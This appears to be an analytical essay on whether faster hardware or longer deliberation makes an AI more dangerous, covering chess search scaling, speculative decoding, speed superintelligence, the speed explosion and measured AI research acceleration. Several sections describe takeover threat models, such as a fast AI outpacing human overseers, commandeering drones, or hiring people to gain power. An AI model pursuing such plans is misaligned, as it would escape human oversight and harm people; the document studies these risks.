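# Faster hardware for an unchanged policy, and more thought before each decision

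## Speeding up a program and letting it think longer

A computer program can do more on a better machine even if none of its code or stored numbers change. It may make its usual choices sooner, or run as several copies at once. It may also use the extra computing power to think longer, meaning that it does more computation before making each choice. The word "faster" covers both cases, and the argument over whether a very fast mind would be dangerous depends a good deal on which one a writer means.

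*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports how much stronger a chess program becomes when it searches longer before each move. The program has a neural network that takes in a position and proposes a move, and a search routine that tries out continuations before the program moves. Its developers rated it on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings gives the expected score between the two players (400 points means odds of ten to one). Its rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which the developers estimate would take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 searches added only 137 of those points.

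Suppose its owner has been running it at 10,000 searches per move and now gets ten times the computing power. She can leave the setting alone and have the same moves in a tenth of the time. The rating stays at 3,114, and nobody reading the list of moves afterwards could tell that the machine had changed. Or she can run ten copies in ten separate games, each of them again playing at 3,114. Or she can raise the setting to 100,000 searches, wait as long as before, and get better moves: the 137 extra points mean an expected score of about 69% against the program's former self. (The last comparison is slightly impure. To keep the graphics card busy, the developers let the search examine sixteen positions at a time at the largest setting and four at the one below, so the routine itself differed a little.)

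### Terms

A *program* here means the code together with the stored parameters, and it stays fixed throughout. A *policy* is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. A policy is unchanged if it gives the same choices, or the same probabilities of choices, for the same observations. One program can therefore have many policies. The chess program, for example, has one policy at 10,000 searches and another at 100,000. Chess programmers use "policy" more narrowly, for the network's raw proposal, but the wider sense is the useful one here.

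A *bounded policy* is one whose program limits the quality of each decision, however fast it runs. The network without search is the clearest example. It makes one pass over the position and produces one move, so it would still play at 1,658 on a machine a thousand times faster.

*Latency* is the time between an observation and the action taken in response. A speed-up of k means that the same machine runs k times faster. If the latency consists entirely of computation, it shrinks by the same factor. *Deliberation* is the computation spent on one decision before acting.

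More thinking time usually helps, but the gain from each doubling shrinks. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) reports matches of 10,000 games in which Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess (a variant in which each player sees only part of the board), played itself with one side getting twice the time per move. The side with more time scored 56.4% when it had an eighth of a second against a sixteenth, and 52.3% when it had sixteen seconds against eight. The gain from doubling the time thus fell from about 45 Elo points to about 16.

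*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) traced programs for ordinary chess from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. Figures of this kind are often quoted, but this one doesn't estimate how much a fixed program gains from more computing power, because the later programs were built on better ideas as well as run on better hardware.

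### Copies, selection and repeated calls

With language models, it is harder to distinguish more copies from more thought. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. An *agent* is a language model that ordinary software calls in a loop and lets use tools such as a code editor.

This report counts repeated model calls as deliberation when later calls use the output of earlier ones. Suppose an agent calls its model ten times to fix one bug. If each call after the first receives the previous attempt and the error message it caused, the ten calls are one deliberation, even though the provider bills them separately. The calls are *parallel copies* if each starts from the original bug report and receives nothing from the others.

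If ten copies each write a fix without reading the others' work, and the owner runs a test suite on all ten and keeps one that passes, the owner is using *selection*. No copy deliberates longer than before, but the copies and the test suite together deliver different fixes than a single copy would, so the combined system has a new policy, possibly a much better one.

How much better depends on a formula that also governs accidents. If an event has probability p in one run, then n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the probability of at least one occurrence is

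1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that fixes the bug 30% of the time will produce at least one working fix in ten independent tries with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The owner benefits only if she can identify the working fix with her tests. The benefit depends just as much on the tries being independent. Ten copies of a program that makes no random draws will all return the same answer to the same bug report, so the tenfold computing power does not raise the chance of a fix. Copies whose mistakes partly coincide usually raise it, but by less than independent copies would.

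### Speculative decoding, where only the speed changes

Guaranteeing that a speed-up leaves the policy unchanged is harder than claiming it, but for language models there is a method with a proof that it does.

Ordinarily, a model generates K tokens in K runs, one after another, because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) observed that traffic between memory and processor often slows these runs and leaves arithmetic capacity idle. Their method uses that capacity to check guesses. A small, fast *draft model* guesses the next several tokens. The large model then computes, in a single parallel run, its own probabilities for every possible token at each of those positions. The procedure keeps guesses from left to right until it rejects one, then replaces the rejected token and discards the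 guesses after it. If it keeps them all, it adds one more token from the large model.

The procedure keeps a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the probability that the large model gives to the token and q is the probability that the draft model gave it. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the normalised positive part of p − q. To compute this distribution, it subtracts the draft model's probability from the large model's for every possible token, sets the negative differences to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.

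In a simple example, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities p = (0.7, 0.3), and the draft model, which overestimates A, gives q = (0.9, 0.1).

- The draft proposes A with probability 0.9. The procedure keeps it with probability 0.7/0.9, so A comes out this way with probability 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 0.7.
- The draft proposes B with probability 0.1. Since 0.3/0.1 exceeds 1, the procedure always keeps it, which contributes 0.1 to B.
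- The remaining probability, 0.2, belongs to rejected A's. The differences p − q are −0.2 for A and 0.2 for B. With the negative one set to zero, all the weight falls on B, so every replacement is a B and B gains another 0.2.

A comes out with probability 0.7 and B with 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is exactly p, so the draft model's bias toward A does not affect the output distribution.

The general proof works the same way. A token reaches the output as a kept guess with probability min(p, q). The total probability of rejection is 1 minus the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens, which equals the sum of the positive parts of p − q. The rescaling therefore cancels, and replacements after rejection add exactly the positive part of p − q to each token's probability. If the draft guessed a token too rarely, the total is q + (p − q) = p. If it guessed the token too often, min(p, q) is already p and nothing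 is added. *LoopSpec* (2026) points out that this holds for any valid draft distribution, so a bad draft model wastes time but cannot alter the text's probabilities.

The time saved depends on the acceptance rate, the sum of min(p, q), which is 0.8 in the example. Leviathan and colleagues calculate that if this rate held at every position and the draft model required no computation, guessing five tokens at a time would yield 3.69 tokens per run of the large model and use 1.63 times as much arithmetic per token as ordinary decoding. They measured a speed-up of two to three times on translation and summarising with T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) gives the same range as typical of the technique.

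The machine does more arithmetic per token here, but none of it is deliberation. The extra work goes into guesses that affect when a token arrives but not its probability, so counting operations alone does not show whether a system is thinking longer.

The guarantee has limits. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023), which presents the same scheme with the letters p and q swapped, claims exactness only "within hardware numerics", because computers round their sums and may round them differently when they process tokens in parallel. Some later variants give up exactness on purpose. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) loosens the test by a tolerance that grows or shrinks with the large model's uncertainty, to reject fewer guesses. With a constant tolerance of 0.1 in the two-token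 example, the procedure would keep a drafted A about 88% of the time, compared with 78% under the exact rule. The system would be faster, but its output probabilities would shift slightly towards the draft model's, to (0.79, 0.21), so the policy would no longer be the same.

### Speed from a smaller model

Other ways of speeding up a model change the model itself. Compression stores the parameters at lower precision or leaves some of them out. Distillation trains a small *student* model to imitate a large one. The student may imitate the large model well, but it isn't guaranteed to make the same choices.

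The chess program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* had such a student. At 100,000 searches per move, the student reached 2,873 Elo and the original reached 3,251, a gap that corresponds to an expected score of about 10% for the student. The student at 100,000 searches was still some 240 points weaker than the original at 10,000. Replacing the original with the student for its speed, and using all of a tenfold gain for deeper search, would therefore have produced a weaker player.

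Until recently, people who wanted a language model to answer in real time generally had to accept a smaller model. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that OpenAI released in early 2026, produces over 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, but it is a smaller model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. By August, OpenAI had put its then most capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Cerebras hardware without shrinking it. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives its speed as up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard rate. A product advertised as fast may therefore be the same model on faster hardware or a different model, so buyers have to ask which one they are getting.

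### Speed and effort as separate settings

Some AI companies now charge extra for faster output from the same model. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes an option that runs "the same model with a faster inference configuration", with no change in capability and up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. For Claude Opus 5.5, it costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard rates of $4 and $20 listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic does not name the technique behind the faster configuration, so customers have to rely on its assurance that the policy is unchanged, whereas speculative decoding has been proved to leave the policy unchanged.

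Latency falls by less than the advertised factor because the model writes faster but the wait for the first token doesn't shrink. If a reply takes 2 seconds to begin and 20 seconds to write, a 2.5-fold increase in writing speed cuts the total from 22 seconds to 10, a factor of 2.2. If the reply is one step in an agent's work and the agent then waits 30 seconds for a test suite to finish, the step shrinks from 52 seconds to 40. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, makes the commercial case for speed with such loops, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits, tests and debugs, waiting for the model each round. Ultrafast generates tokens up to eight times faster than the standard mode of the same model, but it doesn't make the agent's tools run faster.

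Anthropic's *Effort* describes a separate control for deliberation, with five levels from low to max that govern how many tokens a model spends on a request, including its reasoning and tool calls. Raising the level increases the number of tokens but not the price per token. The model takes longer and tends to do better on hard problems, though for Claude Fable 5.2 Anthropic advises that the middle level, "high", already provides most of the gain and that the top level often adds little.

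A customer can therefore run one model fast at low effort, run it slowly at maximum effort, or pay for both high speed and maximum effort. The chess player's owner faced the same choice between quicker moves and deeper search. The speed setting is meant to change the latency without changing the policy, while the effort setting changes the policy but uses the same program.

### Whether speed alone raises risk

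Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run out of 10,000, and its owner completes 1,000 independent runs a day. By the formula above, the chance of at least one harmful run on a given day is about 9.5%. On a machine ten times faster, she can complete 10,000 runs a day, and the chance rises to about 63%. The agent's policy has not changed, so the risk per run and the risk for a fixed amount of work are the same as before.

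People disagree about whether speeding up an agent makes it more dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *speed superintelligence* for a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. One view is that such speed can make a mind dangerous even if none of its individual thoughts is better than a person's. Others hold that a mind with limited abilities reaches the same limit at any speed, only sooner. A third view is that the danger comes from people being unable to intervene, because a run of bad actions can end before they notice the first. A fourth view is that faster hardware seldom increases speed alone, because if the owner limits a program's thinking in seconds rather than steps, each faster chip lets the program think more.

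## The view that speed alone can make a mind dangerous

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of someone's brain detailed enough to behave as that person would, running on fast hardware. He gives two figures in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* reprints. At ten thousand times the speed of a brain, the emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours times a million is 913 years, so this is about right.)

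Bostrom writes that to such a mind, "events in the external world appear to unfold in slow motion". If a friend dropped a teacup, a mind running at ten thousand times normal speed could order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap before the cup reached the carpet. He allows several hours for the fall, but a cup dropped from a height of one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, which such a mind would experience as an hour and a quarter.

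The emulation's program is no better than the brain it copies. In the thesis example, it does the same work sooner, but in the cup example, it has an hour to deliberate before a single decision. Someone who caught the cup after an hour's planning would not be following the policy of the original person, who had no time to plan. People who hold this view count both examples as speed because neither needs a better program.

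### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes speed from two other ways of surpassing people, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that divide into parts. Its owner can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

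The three forms are good at different tasks, so they differ in what Bostrom calls *direct reach*. He thinks their *indirect reach* is the same, because each could eventually produce the others. A fast mind with centuries of subjective time could do the research needed to design a better mind. Much of the fear of speed depends on this step, because it turns a mind that is only fast into one that also thinks better.

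The guide also compares a faster mind with a larger group. One person working ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one person would. A group needs a task that it can divide, and its members lose time talking to each other. The guide concludes that a fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can do. A group may contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another. This assumes that the mind can vary its approach, which a bounded policy may be unable to do.

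Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that time is valuable because it lets events happen one after another. He calls this "serial causal depth". Nobody could invent the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, and Intel does not get new generations of chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about a hundred consecutive steps, however many neurons take part.

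Computers can carry out far more consecutive steps than people can. Yudkowsky estimates that if people had talked without pause for 150,000 years, one utterance every five seconds, the conversation would be about 10^12 utterances long. A 2013 processor could carry out about 10^14 operations in a row in a single day. An utterance involves much more than a multiplication, as he concedes, so we can't use the comparison to work out how fast a machine could think.

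### The speed explosion

If fast minds design computers, they might make themselves faster. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls this the *speed explosion*. He traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, which begins, "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work."

Suppose AI systems as capable as human engineers take over the design of processors. They need two years for the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next two subjective years take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on. After n doublings, the elapsed time is

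2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4(1 − 2^−n) years.

The total never exceeds four years. The designers would reach a thousandfold speed-up about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and in theory their speed would then go to infinity. Chalmers expects physical limits to stop the process first, though he thinks those limits are far above human speed.

He distinguishes this from an *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design more intelligent machines. Either could happen without the other, and he does not count an increase in speed with no other relevant change as an increase in intelligence. By 2013 Yudkowsky had come to think it unlikely that gains in hardware speed would be a key ongoing factor, because he expected more from better algorithms and from AI spreading onto existing machines. Intel's new factories had hardly raised the serial speed of processors since 2004. He still expected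 some very fast thinking to arrive eventually, since processors already take consecutive steps much faster than brains.

### Critch's slow-motion video

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, makes the case by showing people a film of a railway platform, slowed so much that the people on it hardly move. He then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people for a year, which would be ten million years to them. People would look to these systems roughly as plants look to us. He prefers this to describing one particular disaster, because listeners tend to think of a way to prevent that disaster and then stop worrying. He tried the argument on about thirty people, half of them with the video, and thought that those who saw it spent longer working out for themselves what might go wrong. Even if the film does persuade people, this informal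 trial doesn't show whether the picture is accurate.

The figure of ten million seems to come from dividing a processor's billion ticks a second by a neuron's hundred or so. A thought takes many ticks, and some of Critch's readers found a hundredfold speed-up far more plausible, partly because of the heat a faster machine would give off. They added that most of the argument still holds at a hundredfold. Current products are closer to that figure. At three quarters of a word per token, GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode, which produces 750 tokens a second, writes about 560 words a second, some 200 times the pace of ordinary speech.

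### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for danger from speed runs roughly as follows.

1. The mind can already do the intellectual work of a capable person, including the planning and research that it would need to gain power.
2. Running it k times faster multiplies the work it completes in a day by something close to k.
3. Its rivals and overseers stay at human speed.
4. It therefore builds up a lead that they cannot close.

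The argument concerns what a fast mind could do with its lead, so concluding that the lead is dangerous also requires a reason to expect that the mind or its owner would do harm. As Yudkowsky remarks, whether it is good or bad for an AI to gain great power depends on its goals.

The strongest support for the conclusion comes from imagining the speeds reversed. One of Critch's readers described two rival firms, one of which gets only four days of work a year. That firm would lose even if its staff were as clever as its rival's and could keep all their plans secret.

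The claim that the mind can already do a capable person's work assumes a human-level policy, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on that assumption. Some of the argument still holds for a narrower policy. If a program that can only find one kind of flaw in other people's software ran a thousand times faster, it might check in a day what used to take it almost three years. Defenders who repaired their systems at the old rate would fall behind, and the damage could be serious. But the program couldn't raise money, negotiate or find a new kind of flaw, so its advantage would end once defenders had removed the old one from every system.

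A narrow program also loses the indirect reach that Bostrom gives to speed. The road from a fast mind to a better one goes through research, and a policy that cannot do research at all does not get there by failing more quickly. (A dog running at a thousand times normal speed is the usual counterexample.)

The claim about rivals is also open to challenge. Any customer can pay for faster output, so a lead that comes from speed alone may hold over people but not over a competitor with the same model and chips.

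### A world that does not speed up

Most critics attack the claim that work per day grows with speed. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the best-known version of this objection in "Thinkism", a late 2008 post on his site, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no one could discover how cells age just by reading everything published and thinking about it. Someone has to run experiments on living things, and these take days, months or years. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times cleverer than ours would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He expects "not much" to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI arrives.

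*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 reply to Bostrom, adds that a mind seeking power would need factories, energy supplies, raw materials and legal permits. Better technology could shorten the work, but only after someone had built that technology. Linch (2026) likewise argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have had the atomic bomb in half the time.

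A simple formula shows how much waiting matters. Let s be the share of a job's original duration that goes on waiting for things that don't speed up. A mind running k times faster cuts the remaining share, 1 − s, to (1 − s)/k. The whole job then takes s + (1 − s)/k of its former time, so the gain is

1/(s + (1 − s)/k).

With s = 0.1 and k = 1,000, the gain is 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9. However large k becomes, the gain stays below 1/s, which is 10 in this case.

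| Share of time spent waiting | Gain at k = 10 | Gain at k = 1,000 | Gain at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

Beyond a certain point, making the mind faster adds little, because the share of time it spends waiting limits the overall speedup. The coding agent that waits 30 of every 52 seconds for its tests can work at most about 1.7 times faster, even with an infinitely fast model.

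Waiting also slows the speed explosion. Suppose building and testing chips takes a tenth of a two-year design cycle, and the designers cannot shorten that time. No cycle can then take less than 0.2 years. Speed eventually doubles about every ten weeks, but it does not reach infinity in a finite time. A thousandfold speed-up takes about 5.6 years instead of just under four.

Energy requirements limit the speed of physical action. One of Critch's critics pointed out that a drone moving a hundred times faster needs about ten thousand times the energy, since kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. An AI that took over an existing drone would make its decisions faster, but could not make it fly faster.

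However, the formula limits only how soon one job can finish, not how many jobs a fast mind can keep going while it waits. Suppose a person in an hour-long negotiation spends six minutes thinking and the rest listening and talking. A mind a thousand times faster would shorten the negotiation by only about six minutes. But its thinking would take just 0.36 seconds, so it could conduct ten thousand such negotiations in the same hour. Critch's defenders had something like this in mind when they imagined an AI talking to thousands of people at once, earning money from a thousand remote jobs, and hiring staff for whatever needed a human body.

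### Ways around the waiting

The formula also treats the waiting share as fixed, but a clever mind would try to reduce it. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to speed up experimental work: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many in parallel, or choose better ones. A better thinker might learn as much from ten experiments as a worse one would from a thousand, and might replace some experiments with simulations.

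Kelly had already answered the point about simulation. Researchers must check a model of a cell against real cells, and those experiments take just as long however fast the researchers think. That seems right for a new model, though less so for one that has already passed many checks. The stronger reply is probably that a faster mind could choose better experiments, but this changes the subject somewhat. A mind that picks ten good experiments out of a thousand candidates has used its speed to deliberate longer, and it gains only if its program can turn the extra thought into better choices.

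*Think Twice* also points to the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all arrived within six years. It estimates that innovation was three or four times faster than in the years before, though it calls the figure subjective. The example shows that determined people can get results sooner in a slow world. But governments did this with money, factories and many more researchers, who thought no faster than before.

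Yudkowsky takes the waiting problem more seriously than Kelly's other opponents do. He agrees that doubling the speed of astronomers would only leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". But he points out that most laboratories, unlike particle accelerators, close at night so that their researchers can sleep, so in most fields the researchers are currently the bottleneck. Theoretical mathematics hardly needs instruments. If researchers became much faster and had to wait for instruments, a sensible organisation would spend money on better ones, although building instruments takes longer than rewriting a program.

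Yudkowsky pictures a fast AI as a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access". Such a civilisation might wait subjective ages for a parcel that takes only a few days to arrive in outside time. In 2013 he thought that if protein structure prediction was a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single protein structures in 2020, after training on structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This gives Kelly's view some support, but only a limited amount, because AlphaFold is a narrow program and Yudkowsky was writing about a general mind.

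### What happens when AI research speeds up

AI research offers a test of the claim about work per day. Most of it happens on computers, so researchers rarely wait for cells to grow or colliders to run, but they do wait for experiments, which need scarce computing power. Forethought, a research group, identifies two obstacles to very fast progress. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new generation of models can take months. Forethought finds plausible ways around both, since better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. AI researchers interviewed for its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster. They suggested that the speedup could come from running smaller experiments, having fewer subtle bugs and stopping unpromising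 runs early, but stressed how uncertain they were.

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers slowness as well as speed by comparing three imagined companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a future AI company, with 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 staff, none better than today's median. AutomatedCorp has fifty years and 200,000 staff, all world-class, and represents a company whose AI researchers run fifty times faster than humans.

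Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If so, he argues, AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and his best guess is about twenty. Anyone who thinks slowing researchers down would be crippling but speeding them up would hardly help has to explain why the present human pace is special. Aliens fifty times slower than us could run the same thought experiment and wrongly conclude that our speed would hardly help them.

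One explanation is that companies have adapted to their current pace. SlowCorp would have about 625,000 chips per researcher and would hardly know how to use them, whereas a company that had always worked that way would have automated much more of its research. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates both the harm of being slow and the benefit of being fast. Critics also argue that researchers learn much only from experiments close to the size of the largest models, and thinking faster does not provide more of those experiments. AutomatedCorp does not test speed alone, since its staff are also better and fifty times as numerous.

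Measurements became available in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was allowed to examine internal data at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

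Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if overall progress doubled, research work must have sped up by more. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have become two to three times faster. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates a speedup of roughly ten times. She compares this to researchers living ten days for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved it no matter how many people it hired.

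Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which is close to her estimate, but such reports are weak support. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the doubling came from AI. Anthropic had a strong reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times faster then takes about 5.3 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but only 3 times as much if computing power doubles. Allowing for extra chips, he puts AI's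 share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, Anthropic bought more computing power to ease the bottleneck, as Yudkowsky expected a sensible organisation to do.

The doubling still counts against the most sceptical position. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it rules out the strong bottleneck views that some economists hold, but that a shortage of computing power could still become a bottleneck later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR has so far seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns.

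One measurement is not enough to predict the effect of further speed-ups. Suppose research labour has become ten times faster and progress has doubled. If the rest of the time is pure waiting, the formula gives s = 0.44, and no further speed-up can raise progress above 2.25 times its original rate. If more labour can always make up for scarce computing power, as in Tadepalli's type of model, another tenfold increase in labour would double progress again. Both models fit the same measurement, and Cotra's tenfold estimate cannot decide between them because she assumed the more flexible one to calculate it.

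Anthropic's researchers used successive models, many copies at once and, as Tadepalli argues, more chips, rather than the same AI system on faster hardware. The evidence therefore supports the claim that much faster intellectual work can speed up a field, at least by a factor of about two, even when the field's other inputs lag behind, but it does not show that a fixed program would have produced the same gain through speed alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, even though METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

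## The view that a faster bounded mind stays bounded

The example of the sped-up dog comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely thinks much faster than a person. He thought "strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed, though he found it hard to say what. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, but the rewired mind would be a new program.

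Vinge thought a fast human mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. In a revised version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At a million times normal speed, three thousand years pass in about 26 hours.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, used the dog to argue against runaway machine intelligence. He writes that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. People's intelligence depends partly on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace these. But he also writes that intelligence is much more than thinking "faster or longer" than someone else, which treats thinking faster and thinking longer as the same change. Searching longer with the same network made the program in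 *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* much stronger. The dog gains nothing from thinking longer about chess because it has no method for turning thought into moves.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, objects that nobody has run the experiment. Trainers have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and he thinks a dog might learn decent chess if it had thousands of years of lessons. But lessons work by changing the dog's brain, so the dog would end up with different stored parameters and therefore a different program. His reply matters for minds that learn as they run, but it doesn't apply to the claim about fixed programs. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points instead to brain emulation, which would presumably start from a human rather than a dog. People already disagreed twenty years earlier about whether a fast human would be a superintelligence.

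### The "Genius dogs" exchange

On 5 October 1997 Bostrom, then a doctoral student, posted *Genius dogs* to the Extropians, a mailing list for people interested in future technology. He asked whether speeding up a human brain enough would make it a superintelligence, and whether the same was true of a dog's brain. Replies, all titled *Re: Genius dogs*, began to arrive the same day.

Anders Sandberg (1997) distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He held that speed raises only the quantitative kind, so an uploaded dog "will remain a dog, even if it lives for millennia". His claim is true by definition for an unchanged policy, but less certain for a mind that uses its extra speed to think longer.

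Hal Finney (1997), a programmer, argued that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they tried. He had proposed testing the effect of longer thinking by giving an average man hard problems from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society, with no time limit. Damien Sullivan (1997) disagreed. He thought a dog could never get to relativity because of its hardware, but a normal person, or one not very far above average, might. Neither had any data. Finney's test would have measured the effect of deliberation, though someone who fails at puzzles might still do better after decades of study.

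Yudkowsky (1997) replied that a fast enough brain counts as a superintelligence if intelligence means operations per second, but not if it means what he called "smartness". IQ tests mix the two because, as Yampolskiy notes, most of them are timed. Suppose a woman could solve 45 of a test's 60 problems with unlimited time but solves only 30 in the time allowed. Thinking faster would raise her score towards 45, but never above it.

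### Hutter's four cases

The AI theorist Marcus Hutter works through the question more systematically in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a response to Chalmers. He imagines a society of software minds on computers that keep getting faster, and asks where the extra computing power goes.

Faster hardware might speed up the whole simulated world, with the minds and their surroundings sped up equally. The inhabitants would deal with each other as before, and without an outside clock they couldn't tell that anything had happened. If they could see the real world, they would see people outside becoming slower, "but not dumber". For a while, people outside could record events in the simulation and replay them in slow motion.

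Speeding up only a mind's surroundings has the same effect on the mind as slowing it down. More information reaches it between actions, much as an office worker gets more done when slow colleagues start to answer promptly. Its decisions become better informed if it has enough computing power to process that information. Even with instant access to all information, a mind with limited computing power could use only a limited amount of it.

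If the mind speeds up but its environment does not, it receives less information per thought but can reflect longer on what it has. Hutter expects this to improve its decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can do with limited information. The program also has to make good use of the extra computing power. Many AI programs are *anytime* algorithms, which can stop at any moment and tend to give better answers the longer they run. Some eventually find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems, but on realistic learning problems they usually level off below it, and a chess network without search would not improve at all.

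Lastly, the extra computing power might go into running more minds at the same speed. Each mind's computing power stays limited, and so does its intelligence, even if its algorithms improve. The society could still produce more inventions per year. Seen as a single organism, it might even be cleverer than its members, as an ant colony seems to be, but Hutter is unsure whether this continues as the colony grows. He sees no clear positive link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

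Hutter concludes that "a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion". This is more cautious than Sandberg's claim, since it allows that a fast mind could think longer and decide better. Hutter also grants that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He asks whether the faster of two programs that behave identically is more intelligent, and leaves the question open.

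### Games with a ceiling

Hutter's simplest example of a limit is a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, where the goal is to win or, failing that, not to lose. An optimal strategy exists, and programs can learn it by playing against themselves. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 different orders, so even a slow computer can check them all. Once a program plays perfectly, it can't improve any further. Running it a million times faster makes it choose its moves sooner, but it still draws against another perfect program.

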